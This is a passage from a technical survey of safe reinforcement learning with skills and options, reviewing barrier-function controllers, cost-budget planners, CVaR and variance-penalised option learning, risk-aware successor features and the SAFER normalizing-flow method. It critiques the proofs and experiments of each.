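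Work on chaining options uses a similar condition for a different purpose. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes how each option brings the agent to a small region of states inside another option's starting region, so that the agent can execute them in sequence. In practice, learned classifiers define the regions, and each handover succeeds only with some probability. If that probability is 95%, a plan with five handovers succeeds 77% of the time. Chaining makes the next option likely to work, but this ensures safety only if the starting regions exclude dangerous states.

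*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) builds the exclusion into its options. If a prediction model shows that a manoeuvre would become unsafe from some state, the system moves that state from the option's starting set to its stopping set. It repeats the check at every time step, so it can abandon a lane change when another car appears. It also has options that last only one step, which let it choose again at any time. A SPiRL-style skill has neither safeguard, since it plays out all ten actions. Even with early stopping, the system needs a safe action to take next, and there may not be one when the car is halfway between two lanes.

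### Skills that preserve a safe set

One way to satisfy the condition is to make every skill preserve the same safe set, so that any skill can follow any other. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, do this for groups of vehicles with control barrier functions. A barrier function b(s) is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car it might be the gap to the car in front minus five metres. The controller may choose only actions for which

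db/dt ≥ −k · b(s),

where k is a positive constant (the general form allows other increasing functions of b). With k = 0.5 per second, a car that is ten metres above the minimum gap may close it at up to 5 m/s, and a car one metre above it at up to 0.5 m/s. At the minimum itself the gap may not shrink at all. It follows that b at time t is at least b(0)e⁻ᵏᵗ, so if it starts out positive it never becomes negative. Since a driver controls acceleration and not the gap directly, Ahmad and colleagues use a higher-order version that limits speed early enough for the brakes to work.

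At each time step, solving a small optimisation problem gives the action that best suits the current skill while satisfying the barrier constraints. A neural network learns the parameters of this problem, such as how strongly to penalise effort and how quickly a vehicle may approach the limit. A high-level policy learns which skill to use. Learning can make the driving better or worse, but neither the network nor the policy can override the constraints, so in theory the vehicles are safe from the first episode.

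The theorem guarantees that the vehicles stay safe if the safety conditions hold at the start and the controller satisfies the barrier constraints throughout. It requires a vehicle model in which the action enters linearly, and each new constraint must already hold when it first applies, for instance when another car comes into view. The theorem also assumes that some action satisfies all the constraints. There may be no such action when cars are on both sides and braking power is limited, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Ahmad and colleagues suggest robust barrier functions when the model is inexact.

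They tested the method in a traffic simulator with five road layouts and 15 to 40 vehicles, using an approximate vehicle model. Between 93% and 99% of vehicles reached their destination, depending on the layout and the version of the algorithm, compared with 11% to 85% for the best competing method in each layout. In several layouts, the success rate was close to 100% from the beginning of training. This is the most important result for violations during training, but it still falls short of the zero violations that the theorem guarantees when its assumptions hold. Failures include crashes, leaving the road and, at least in some tests, getting stuck until time ran out, so the success rate alone does not show how often the safety conditions failed.

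The ablations suggest that the barrier constraints account for most of the success rate. When the researchers kept the hierarchy but replaced the barrier-based skills with ordinary controllers, the success rate fell to 0 in four layouts and 14% in the fifth. When they kept the barrier functions but chose skills at random, it was still between 65% and 94%. A flat policy scored 0 in every layout, but it was trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour instead of barrier constraints, so the comparison doesn't show how well a flat policy with those constraints would have done.

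### Options with a cost budget

Barrier functions aim to prevent all violations. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) allows some harm and limits its expected amount. Its planner, COBeTS, is for robots whose own state is uncertain. The planner is given a model of the environment and hand-written options, so nothing is learned. Before each choice, it simulates many sequences of options, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated harm fits the remaining allowance. While an option runs, the robot subtracts each step's expected harm from the allowance.

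Fewer decisions also make the search much smaller. If each decision has ten possible continuations, a search 30 steps ahead covers about 1,000 branches with ten-step options, compared with 10³⁰ for single actions.

Jamgochian and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the episode stays within the original budget if every option satisfies the budget left when it is selected, however little time the planner has to search. The proof relies on a formal definition of satisfying the budget that counts all expected cost from that point on, including the cost of later options. Their informal description says only that the option keeps to the budget while it is in control.

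The informal reading would not be enough. Suppose the budget is 0.1, there is no discounting, and every option has a 10% chance of a skid, which the robot notices and which then carries it into a forbidden area at a cost of 1. Each option has an expected cost of 0.1, so it fits the budget. If no skid happens, nothing is subtracted, and the next option may use the same 0.1 again. After ten options, the expected cost is 0.65. The small risks accumulate again, but the budget does not reflect them because it stays at 0.1 until a skid happens.

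The proof is sound under the formal definition, but its assumption is close to its conclusion. The assumption already requires the expected cost of the whole episode, measured at the first decision, to be within the budget. Whoever writes the options has to ensure this, and checking each controller separately isn't enough.

The experiments compared COBeTS with two flat planners on four simulated problems. In one, a robot on a line had to locate itself before heading for its goal, while avoiding a nearby forbidden region. COBeTS earned an average reward of 68.6 with an average cost of 0.027, against a budget of 0.1. The better flat planner earned 5.9 with a cost of zero. Across the four problems, the flat planners' average cost exceeded the budget in only one of eight cases. Options mostly increased reward within the same cost limit. In the two robot-vacuum problems, the flat planners stayed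 safe largely by wandering without reaching the goal.

COBeTS was safer than the flat planner when both had little time to search. With options that were all feasible from the start, it kept to the budget even after few simulations, whereas the flat planner needed many more. This benefit came from preparing the options carefully beforehand.

The guarantee also covers only one episode. If each violation counts as 1, a budget of 0.1 per episode allows an average of 100 violations over 1,000 episodes.

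### A flat method with a guarantee during learning

COBeTS starts with a model of its environment, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn how its environment behaves. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) addresses this problem without skills. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws many possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a distribution over functions. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that keeps the expected cost within a tightened limit in every sampled version.

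The argument for safety has two steps. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to lie within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. Nobody knows which one it is, but a policy that meets the limit in all of them also meets it in that one. The tightening then covers the remaining difference. It equals

ζ · √dₓ · T² · C_max / σ,

where dₓ is the number of state variables, T the length of the episode, C_max the highest possible cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. As data arrive, the algorithm clips the samples to the range that is still plausible, so the restrictions become less severe and the policy can improve.

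Under the theorem's assumptions, there is a probability of at least 1 − 2δ that every policy the algorithm executes during the entire run meets the cost limit. This probability doesn't decline as episodes accumulate, because the algorithm draws its samples once and the statistical bounds cover all episodes together. Vignola and colleagues also consider drawing new samples for each episode. They would then use the union bound to divide the allowance for error among the episodes, giving episode n (counted from zero) a share of 6δ/(π²(n + 1)²). These shares add up to δ over infinitely many episodes, with about 61% going to the first.

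The safety theorem requires three assumptions. First, the noise must be Gaussian. Second, the true dynamics may differ from a known prior model only by a function whose size and roughness, measured by a particular norm, stay below a known bound. Third, at least one policy must be safe, with some margin, under all the dynamics that the prior model allows. The algorithm cannot supply this initial safe policy itself, and Vignola and colleagues note that no policy can be certified without such knowledge.

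The paper states explicitly that its guarantee concerns expected cost per episode, so an individual episode may exceed the limit and violations can add up over a run, as with COBeTS. Performance can also suffer, because the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy only among those it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. It may never find a better one on the other side of an unsafe region.

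The accuracy that the theory requires can be very hard to reach. For a robot with four state variables, episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, keeping the tightening to 0.01 would require one sampled model to match the true dynamics to within 5 × 10⁻⁸, two million times smaller than the noise. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large. They used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes, and most of these experiments also used a quicker sampling method that the theory does not cover. On two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it on both.

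The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The controller acted 60 times per second, with delays in the motors and position measurements. Cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. A safe but mediocre policy first drove the car for about seven minutes to collect 25,000 real transitions. The models were trained on this data, and the car then learned online for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average cost estimate incurred higher costs during training.

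The race car test used five neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, and the paper states that the theorems do not carry over to this version. The results are averages over three runs. Even if none of the 225 episodes exceeded the limit, the rule of three would only bound the risk per episode at about 1.3%, and even that bound does not strictly apply because the policy kept changing. The test is still encouraging evidence that requiring several models to agree on safety works on a real machine.

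This guarantee comes from how the algorithm handles uncertainty about the dynamics. It does not involve skills, but a similar argument could probably apply to a policy that chooses among them.

### Why a risk-averse goal does not make learning safe

An agent with a risk-averse objective, such as optimizing CVaR, may still take risks while it learns. The objective describes the policy the agent is looking for, and finding that policy may require trying actions with unknown and possibly bad outcomes. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin et al., 2019) presents an algorithm that deliberately tries such actions. It aims to find the policy with the best CVaR of reward, where the worst outcomes are the lowest returns, using as little experience as possible.

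The algorithm estimates the distribution of future returns for every state and action. It then moves c/√n of the probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one, where c is a constant and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. This makes rarely tried actions look better than they do in the data, so the agent tries them.

Suppose that an action has returned 0 once and 10 three times, that the best possible return is 20, and that α is 25%. The CVaR of these four results is 0. With c = 0.5, the algorithm moves 25% of the probability from the lowest return to the best possible one, which removes the 0 from the estimate and raises the CVaR to 10. After 100 trials with the same proportions, it moves only 5%, and the CVaR is 2. The algorithm thus ignores the bad outcome when evidence is scarce but gives it more weight as trials accumulate. SBSRL treats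 uncertainty in the opposite way, requiring a policy to be acceptable even in the least favourable of its sampled models.

Keramati and colleagues distinguish their aim from safe exploration and recommend the method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. The method's optimism would be dangerous for a robot that breaks when it falls, no matter how cautious the final policy is.

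Yet fast learning can itself reduce harm. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes where the agent chose insulin doses, researchers compared the optimistic agent with one that had the same CVaR objective but explored by sometimes acting at random. They counted the episodes during learning in which a patient's blood glucose became severely high or low. For three simulated adults, the share of severe episodes was 4.2%, 1.4% and 1.7% with optimism, and 11.2%, 2.3% and 3.3% with random exploration. Because the agents had the same objective, the difference came entirely from how they explored. The optimistic agent did not eliminate severe episodes, but it had fewer of them, probably because it found a good policy sooner and spent fewer episodes with a bad one.

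## Experiments on skills trained with risk in the objective

A risk-averse objective may produce safer skills, but it does not make the learning process safe. Three studies from 2016 to 2019 include a measure of risk in the objective used to train an agent's options or the policy that chooses among them. All three define risk in terms of reward, not a separate cost signal, so their results do not translate directly into numbers of falls or collisions.

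### Maximising the chance of success

In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016) replaced expected reward with the probability that total reward reaches a threshold within a fixed number of time steps. They call their model a probabilistic-goal semi-Markov decision process. "Semi-Markov" means that one decision may last several time steps, as it does when the agent chooses a skill.

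Under this objective, the value of a further reward depends on how much the agent has already collected. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore add the accumulated reward to the state, much as Bäuerle and Ott did for CVaR. The agent then receives a single new reward at the end, which is 1 if the accumulated total has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this new reward equals the probability of success, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods can maximise it.

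Like value at risk, the objective does not depend on how bad the failures are. If the threshold is 1, a skill that always earns 0.9 never succeeds, while one that earns 2 with probability 10% and loses 50 otherwise succeeds 10% of the time. The agent prefers the second skill, however large the loss.

The algorithm, SARiCoS, starts from a given set of skills and attaches an adjustable number to each, such as how hard to kick the ball when dribbling. The high-level policy picks a skill, and its number is drawn from a second distribution, which also depends on the state. SARiCoS learns the policy and this distribution by policy gradient, taking larger steps for the distribution. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the step sizes, the parameters converge with probability one to a local optimum. The theorem does not bound the failures during learning or guarantee that the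 final probability of success is high.

The researchers tested SARiCoS in a simulator from the RoboCup robot soccer competition. One striker, with skills for moving to the ball, dribbling and shooting, plays against a goalkeeper for at most 150 time steps. The reward includes small bonuses for sensible play, such as dribbling outside the penalty box and shooting from near it. It also includes a score term that is positive when the striker's team is ahead and negative when it is behind. The researchers set the threshold at 1 and ran three training trials of 20,000 episodes each.

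When the team was a goal behind, the striker learned to kick hard, with an average dribbling power of about 100 out of 150. Per 100 test episodes, it scored 74.3 goals and the goalkeeper captured the ball 21 times. When the team was a goal ahead, the striker dribbled slowly until its total passed the threshold and then stood on the ball. Per 100 episodes, it scored 1.3 goals, lost the ball 7.3 times and let the time run out 90.3 times. Mankowitz and colleagues compare this to the time-wasting of human teams protecting a lead.

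The behaviour follows from the objective and the reward. Once the total reward is above the threshold, another goal adds nothing to the objective, and the bonus for being ahead keeps the total up while the striker stands still. The striker does not need the time left as an input, since its state contains only positions and accumulated reward. If losing the ball counted as a safety violation, the same objective would produce almost three times as many violations when the team is behind. SARiCoS adapts the amount of risk to the situation, so it can also increase risk.

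Mankowitz and colleagues also trained a striker on ordinary expected reward in the losing situation. It scored only 1.7 goals per 100 episodes, because it learned to collect the small bonuses and stand on the ball. With the penalty for being behind, these bonuses are not enough to reach the threshold, so the SARiCoS striker had to look for a strategy that earned more. The comparison shows that a probability objective can help an agent do well despite a badly designed reward, but it does not isolate the contribution of the skills, because both strikers had them.

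*Situationally Aware Options* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2017), by the same researchers, keeps the earlier decision process and algorithm but calls the adjustable number "vigor", the force with which the agent executes an option. Risk becomes one of several things that such a number could control. "Vigor" seems to describe dribbling power more accurately.

### Penalising unpredictable outcomes

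Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, built on the option-critic method. Option-critic learns the options' internal policies and stopping rules together with the policy that chooses among them, so nobody has to design the options by hand. Jain and colleagues added a penalty on the temporal-difference error, which measures how much an outcome differs from what the agent expected:

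δ = reward + γ · (estimated value afterwards) − (estimated value before).

If the estimates are right on average, δ averages zero and its mean square is its variance. The new objective is the expected value of the first state and option in an episode, minus ψ times the mean square of δ at that state and option. The weight ψ sets how strongly the agent avoids outcomes that differ from its estimates.

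This penalty counts good and bad surprises equally, so an option that sometimes earns far more than expected looks as risky as one that sometimes causes damage. A skill that reliably breaks something gets no penalty once the agent has learned to expect the damage. The definition in the derivation also averages over the possible next states, which makes δ zero everywhere when the values are exact. The algorithm avoids this problem by using the δ of individual sampled transitions, which does reflect randomness.

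The first test was a grid of four rooms. Reaching the goal earned 50, ordinary cells earned 0, and a patch of slippery cells gave a random reward between −15 and 15. Since the slippery cells also average 0, an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to avoid them. Jain and colleagues trained four options for 600 episodes in each of 200 runs. With ψ = 0.05, returns varied less and the agent went around the slippery patch, which ordinary option-critic crossed.

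Jain and colleagues define safety as fewer visits to undesirable states during learning, but they counted visits during testing, over 80 trials. The lower spread in the learning curves is indirect evidence that the agent also avoided the slippery cells for part of training. In any case, a slippery cell does no harm on average.

Their second test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, comes closer to measuring accidents during training. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so a higher learning curve means the pole falls less often per time step. The curve, averaged over 50 trials, rose faster with ψ = 0.25 than without the penalty. This suggests fewer falls in training, although the researchers did not report a count.

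They also trained agents on three Atari games for 80 million frames each. The table gives average scores over 100 test games, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game | No penalty | Best penalty weight | ψ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | 2,285 (757) | 2,711 (599) at ψ = 0.10 | 2,290 (855) |
| Amidar | 761 (204) | 925 (212) at ψ = 0.10 | 459 (108) |
| Q\*bert | 16,881 (6,107) | 17,642 (3,347) at ψ = 0.05 | 298 (134) |

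The best weight improved the score in every game, but the researchers chose it for each game after seeing the results. The scores are also sensitive to the weight. In Amidar, ψ = 0.05 reduced the score to 569, and in Q\*bert, ψ = 0.15 reduced it to 1,478. The gain in Q\*bert is only about one standard error, and the standard deviations measure variation across repeated games, not across repeated training runs.

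It is unclear why the penalty helps in these games. It applies only to the first decision of an episode, and a game of MsPacman always begins in nearly the same position. Penalising surprise there gives the agent little direct information about dangerous corners later in the game. This limitation matters less in the four-room grid, because episodes begin in random cells. Jain and colleagues suggest that future work extend the penalty to every decision.

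The comparison with flat methods, which don't use options, is weaker still, because their scores come from earlier publications and those agents had no risk penalty. The penalised options beat them in MsPacman and Amidar but not in Q\*bert, where the flat method A3C scored 21,308. In MsPacman, the best flat method scored 2,251, only slightly less than options without a penalty, so most of the lead over flat methods comes from the penalty. In Amidar, options already scored 761 without the penalty, against 284 for the best flat method, so most of the lead there doesn't depend on it.

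### A limit on the worst tenth of episodes

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, brought CVaR into option learning because engineers often train options in a simulator whose physical parameters, such as friction or the robot's weight, do not match reality. Options trained for average parameters can fail badly under unusual ones, while training for the worst parameters can make options too conservative, even if the worst case almost never occurs.

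The method, Option Critic with CVaR Constraint (OC3), looks for a compromise. Let C be the loss of an episode, the discounted sum of its costs. In the experiments, the cost of a step is simply the negative of its reward. OC3 solves

minimise E[C] subject to CVaR(C) ≤ d.

Both quantities account for randomness within an episode and the random draw of the physical parameters. A rare combination of parameters therefore influences the options in proportion to its probability, whereas worst-case training gives it full weight.

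Hiraoka and colleagues substitute the minimisation formula for CVaR, with its trial threshold v, and add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

L = E[C] + λ · (v + E[max(0, C − v)]/α − d).

The algorithm lowers L by changing the options and v, and raises it by changing λ. As in the method of Chow and Ghavamzadeh, which OC3 extends, the state includes a number x that starts at v and tracks the accumulated loss. If x is negative at the end of the episode, the agent receives an additional penalty of λ · |x|/α.

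For example, suppose there is no discounting, v is −300, which corresponds to a total reward of 300, and α is 10%. The number x starts at −300 and rises by 5 whenever the robot earns a reward of 5. An episode with a total reward of 350 ends at x = 50 and adds no penalty. An episode with a total of 250 ends at x = −50 and adds a penalty of 500λ, which is 100 when λ = 0.2. Each unit of reward below 300 then counts three times, once in the ordinary loss and twice in the penalty.

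After each batch of episodes, OC3 makes three kinds of update:

- It adjusts the options and the policy that chooses among them, using the loss with the additional cost included. Internal policies shift towards actions with a lower expected loss, and the high-level policy towards better options. An option becomes more likely to stop in states where switching promises a lower loss than continuing.
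- It changes v in proportion to λ · (P(C > v)/α − 1). If 20% of episodes lose more than v and α is 10%, the bracket equals 1 and v rises. It settles when exactly 10% of episodes lose more.
- It raises λ when the estimated CVaR is above d and lowers it when the estimate is below. If the worst tenth of episodes is still too bad, the additional cost grows.

(In the published formula for v, the indicator also counts episodes with no excess loss, which would make v rise forever. The authors presumably meant only episodes that exceed v.)

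Because x is part of the state, every component of the policy can react to a bad start. The high-level policy can pick a more cautious option when the episode has gone badly, and an option can stop early. With SPiRL-style latent skills, the policy could use x only when choosing the next skill, since a skill's ten actions are fixed once it starts.

The derivation assumes that the physical parameters are drawn independently in each state and time step, but a real robot's weight does not change from one step to the next. Suppose the ground is slippery with probability 10%. If the ground condition is redrawn at every step, all episodes have about the same share of slippery steps. If it is fixed for an episode, one episode in ten is slippery throughout, so the worst tenth of episodes is much worse than with redrawing, although the average share of slippery steps is the same. Hiraoka and colleagues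 suggest that an implementation may draw one set of parameters per episode, which would capture this clustering, but their gradient theorems do not strictly cover that case.

### How the robots performed

The experiments used three simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Walker2D are two-legged robots that move in a plane, and HopperIceBlock is a one-legged robot that has to jump over or slide across a slippery block. The researchers varied parameters such as torso mass, ground friction and joint damping. In one version of each task, the values came from a truncated bell-shaped distribution. In the other, each parameter had a common and a rare value. For instance, HalfCheetah's torso had a mass of 1 with 90% probability and 13 with 10% probability.

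The tail level α was 10%. There were 36 training trials per condition, and OC3 competed with three baselines built on the same option-learning algorithm:

- average-case training, which minimises expected loss;
- worst-case training, which assumes the most harmful parameters at every step;
- tail-only training, which discards all but the worst 10% of episodes in each batch and learns from those.

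Hiraoka and colleagues set d for each task to the best CVaR that any baseline had achieved, so the constraint would not be easy to meet. The table gives this limit as a reward, so the average reward over the worst tenth of episodes had to be at least the value shown.

| Task | Required reward in the worst tenth | Trials that met the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, continuous | 106.1 | 36 of 36 |
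| Walker2D, continuous | 1,169.9 | 35 of 36 |
| HopperIceBlock, continuous | 441.3 | 35 of 36 |
| HalfCheetah, two-valued | −214.9 | 36 of 36 |
| Walker2D, two-valued | 905.1 | 35 of 36 |
| HopperIceBlock, two-valued | 331.7 | 36 of 36 |

OC3 thus met the limit in 213 of 216 trials. On average it had a better CVaR than all three baselines in every task, and a higher average reward than worst-case and tail-only training. Hiraoka and colleagues do not claim that it also had a higher average reward than average-case training, and there is no reason to expect this, since average-case training optimises average reward.

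OC3 had a better CVaR than tail-only training, which is more surprising because tail-only training targets the tail directly. One likely reason is that tail-only training discards nine tenths of its data. An agent that learns only from its worst episodes may also have trouble learning to walk well. OC3 learns from every episode and gives the bad ones more weight. It also had an advantage in the comparison because the researchers chose its limit after seeing the baselines' results.

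The learned options explain the improvement. On HalfCheetah, OC3 learned one option for running and another for stabilising the body, and it used the second mainly when the robot's physical parameters were unusual. The stabilising option resembles the "regain balance" skill that someone might design by hand for a legged robot, but OC3 learned it by optimising its objective.

On HopperIceBlock, the hopper from average-case training leaned far forward as it ran. It cleared the block easily at the usual friction of 2.0, but slipped and fell at the rare friction of 0.1. The OC3 hopper kept its torso upright. It jumped onto the block and slid across at the usual friction, but at the rare friction it stopped in front of the block and stayed there, so it did not fall but also did not complete the task. A designer concerned with safety would probably welcome this, though the evidence is example trajectories,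 not a count of falls.

In a further test, the researchers drew the parameters from a uniform distribution whose range they could widen beyond the training range. OC3 did better than average-case training when the range was wide, which suggests that its options also tolerate some errors in the assumed distribution.

### From robust options to safer exploration

These results are good evidence that a CVaR constraint makes finished options more robust, but there are several gaps in the argument that such options also make exploration safer.

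OC3 defines loss as negative reward, so its constraint does not distinguish harm from low reward. A robot that shuffles along for the whole episode and earns 300 has the same loss as one that earns 300 by running and then crashes into the ground. Loss and harm often coincide for walking robots, because a fall usually ends the episode and its rewards, but a robot can also improve its worst episodes by moving faster before it falls. Replacing negative reward with a separate safety cost in the constraint would fix this with little change to the mathematics, but the existing results do not show how well the modified method would work.

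As with other risk-averse objectives, the constraint also does not cover policies early in training, when the options are poor and λ has had little time to respond. OC3 needs bad episodes to learn about the tail. According to the paper, each trial made 977 updates with 10,240 trajectories per update, or about ten million in total, although 10,240 may be the number of time steps instead. If it is the number of trajectories, about a million of them were in the worst tenth of their batch. Bad episodes use only computing time in a simulator, but a physical robot might not survive them. The study does not report how often the robots fell during training, so it cannot show whether OC3 reduced or increased violations during that time.

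The study also does not isolate the effect of options, because all four methods used them. Hiraoka and colleagues point out that a policy with a single option is equivalent to a flat policy, but they did not report a comparison between OC3 with one option and the full version. That comparison would have shown whether a flat policy under the same CVaR constraint could learn to stabilise itself just as well without the stabilising option.

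OC3 could plausibly reduce accidents during learning in one setting, where engineers train the options in simulation and a real robot then continues learning with them. A robot that starts with options robust to unexpected friction should fall less in its first hours than one whose options suit only average conditions. The test with wider parameter ranges gives some support for this, but it used fixed options. As Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge, OC3 does not update its beliefs about the physical parameters from real observations, so a robot that continued to learn would need another method to do so.

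### Counting failures while reusing behaviour

The later study *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021) did count failures during learning, but it reused whole policies instead of short skills. Its agent faces a series of tasks that share an environment but have different rewards, and it uses the policies from earlier tasks to act in new ones.

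The method describes each step by a list of features, such as whether the agent picked up a certain kind of object or fell into a trap. A task's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights **w**. For every old policy, the agent learns the expected total **m** of each feature and a matrix Σ that describes how the totals vary and move together. When a new task arrives with new weights, it can immediately score the old policy as

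**m** · **w** − (κ/2) · **w**ᵀΣ**w**.

The first term is the expected return, and the second is a penalty on its variance, weighted by κ. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest score under any of its old policies, so its behaviour may combine parts of several. Averages of features are called successor features, and adding Σ makes them risk-aware. Gimelfarb and colleagues chose variance partly because CVaR depends on percentiles, which cannot be computed from **m** and Σ in this way.

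They prove a guarantee for the entropic utility, which this score approximates. If the evaluation of each old policy is off by at most ε, the combined policy is worse than the best old one by at most 2ε times the number of remaining steps. The guarantee covers the trade-off between return and variance, so it does not bound the number of failures.

In the main experiment, the agent learned 128 navigation tasks in a grid of four rooms, with 20,000 steps for each. It collected objects whose values changed from task to task. Some cells contained traps that went off with a probability of 5% per step. A triggered trap subtracted 2 points, ended the episode and counted as a failure. Over 30 runs with κ = 2, the risk-aware agent had fewer and fewer failures per task as it gained experience. The same method without the variance penalty had slightly more failures in later tasks than in earlier ones,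 but it earned more reward than the risk-aware agent because some valuable objects lay near the traps.

Both agents reused their old policies in the same way, but only the one with the risk penalty became safer over time. This is the most direct evidence in these studies on whether reused behaviour or risk information makes learning safer. Reuse did reduce the amount of reward lost to caution. Raising the penalty from 0 to 4 reduced the total reward by about 25%, compared with about 75% for another policy-reuse method that penalised temporal-difference errors. However, the two penalties have different scales, so the same setting may not make both methods equally cautious.

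A second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, shows why failure counts should be read alongside task performance. The arm trained on four target positions, and the researchers regularly tested it on eight others without letting it learn from them. Hidden danger zones surrounded six of the twelve targets. The risk-aware agent with successor features had far fewer failures on the test targets than the risk-neutral version, because it held the arm close to the target but outside the zone. Agents without successor features failed often at first and less often later. Gimelfarb and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to poor generalisation, because these agents never learned to reach the danger zones around some targets.

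The agent in these experiments chooses a new action at every step, so the results don't cover the main structural danger of skills, which is committing to a sequence of actions. The results also depend on features the researchers supplied, including one that identifies failures. More recent methods for skills often handle safety outside the objective. Ahmad and colleagues (2025) enforce barrier constraints while a skill is running, and Zhang and Guo (2026) use a separate predictor to estimate a skill's risk before it starts. Such a predictor needs examples of safe and unsafe skills, which must come from recordings or from the robot's own accidents.

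## How skills and their risks are learned from demonstrations

SAFER, by Slack and colleagues, uses recorded accidents to train the model that produces the robot's actions, so that it rarely produces harmful ones. Safe Skill Planning (SSkP), by Zhang and Guo, leaves the skill model unchanged and trains a separate risk predictor, which a planner uses to assess each skill before it is run. SAFER also treats any recorded action without a violation as safe, whereas SSkP does not treat a skill as safe just because no violation followed.

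### SAFER: making harmful actions unlikely

Slack and colleagues consider a robot that will face many tasks with different dangers. A household robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot, and writing a cost function for every such case would be impractical. Recording behaviour and labelling each action as harmful or not is easier. When the robot later learns a new task, it receives only a reward for success, so the labelled recordings are its only source of information about harm.

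The core of SAFER is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network f that turns a vector z into an action a and can also recover z from a. The vector z follows a standard normal distribution, which the flow reshapes into a distribution over actions. In state s, the density of an action is

p(a | s, u) = N(f⁻¹(a)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(a)/∂a|,

where N is the standard normal density and u is a safety variable. The determinant accounts for stretching. If f simply doubles z, for instance, the actions spread over twice the range and their density halves. Because the formula is exact, training can directly raise the density of some actions and lower that of others.

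The safety variable u consists of eight numbers that a second network infers from a window of 16 recent states. In the experiments, these states are camera images of a robot arm, and an earlier image may show an obstacle that the arm now hides. The two networks train together to maximise

E[log p(a_safe | s, u) − ρ · log p(a_unsafe | s, u)] − KL(q(u | recent states), p(u)).

The first term rewards a high density for safe actions from successful attempts, and the second, with weight ρ, rewards a low density for actions labelled unsafe. The objective is called contrastive because it contrasts good and bad examples. The last term keeps the inferred distribution q of the safety variable close to a fixed distribution p(u).

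Slack and colleagues derive this objective from a chance constraint, which requires that, over the possible values of u, the density of an unsafe action exceed a small threshold only with low probability. By Markov's inequality, this probability is at most the average density divided by the threshold, which gives a lower bound on the original objective. They then replace the density with its logarithm for numerical stability. Since log x is less than x, the new objective subtracts less and is no longer a lower bound. It is still a sensible way to separate safe from unsafe actions, but a high value does not show that the model meets the chance constraint.

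The logarithm also has no lower limit, so the objective keeps growing as the density of an unsafe action approaches zero. Slack and colleagues therefore limit the size of the gradients and freeze the term if it starts to diverge. They tried only very small values for the term's weight ρ, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. With ρ = 10⁻⁴, making an unsafe action a thousand times less likely raises the objective by 0.0007, and a 0.07% drop in the density of a safe action cancels the gain. The model will therefore avoid unsafe actions mainly where doing so barely lowers the density of safe ones.

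On a new task, the flow stays fixed while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy over z. At every time step, the policy picks a z, the second network computes the mean of u from the latest images, and the flow outputs one action. SAFER therefore abstracts actions but doesn't extend them in time. Although Slack and colleagues use the term "skills", an episode of 1,000 steps still requires 1,000 decisions, as it does with a flat method. The robot can react to a slip immediately, but it doesn't get the benefit of making fewer decisions. If SAFER reduces violations, that is evidence that training action models on labelled harm helps, but only weak evidence about skills that last several steps.

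### A safe range of latent actions

The most likely value of z is zero, so Slack and colleagues expect the safest actions to lie near the centre of the latent space. They argue that, for some η, any z whose components all lie between −η and η produces an action that causes no violation, in every state and for every u. A policy that can output only such z would therefore cause no violations, however little it had learned.

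The argument requires every state to have at least one safe action, which rules out the irrecoverable states that make legged robots hard to keep safe. It also requires the trained flow to be optimal, meaning that every safe action has a much higher density than every unsafe one, in every state and for every u. The argument is then that, because values of z near zero have the highest density, unsafe actions must correspond to values far from zero, and some η separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

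This last step ignores the determinant. An action can have a low density because its z is far from zero or because the flow stretches the space around it. Suppose an action is a single number between −1.5 and 1.5, and actions in the middle third make the arm hit an obstacle that it could pass on either side. A well-trained flow gives 1% of the probability to the middle third and 49.5% to each side, so safe actions are about 50 times as dense as unsafe ones. An invertible flow in one dimension has to preserve order, so z = 0 maps to the median action, which is in the middle of the unsafe range. All z between −0.0125 and 0.0125 produce collisions.

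Tightening the range makes more of the actions unsafe in this example. If z follows its normal distribution within the range, 1.5% of actions are unsafe at η = 1, 12.6% at η = 0.1 and all of them at η = 0.0125. A real arm has several action dimensions, so its flow can more easily route the centre around an obstacle, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. The proof also infers a single bound for all states from the bounds for individual states, even though those could become arbitrarily small.

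The assumption of an optimal flow is also strong because a robot on a new task will meet states that are missing from the recordings, and generative models are unreliable in such states. Training on labelled accidents leaves fewer such states but does not eliminate them.

In practice, Slack and colleagues fit η to the recordings and accept some unsafe actions, because a range that excluded them all could be too narrow to solve the task. The procedure starts with a large η and uses the inverse flow to compute z for every labelled action. From the actions within the range, it samples a set with the desired share of safe ones (85% in the main experiments). It then sets η to the largest absolute component of any z in the sample, and repeats these steps until at least that share of the recorded actions within the range are safe.

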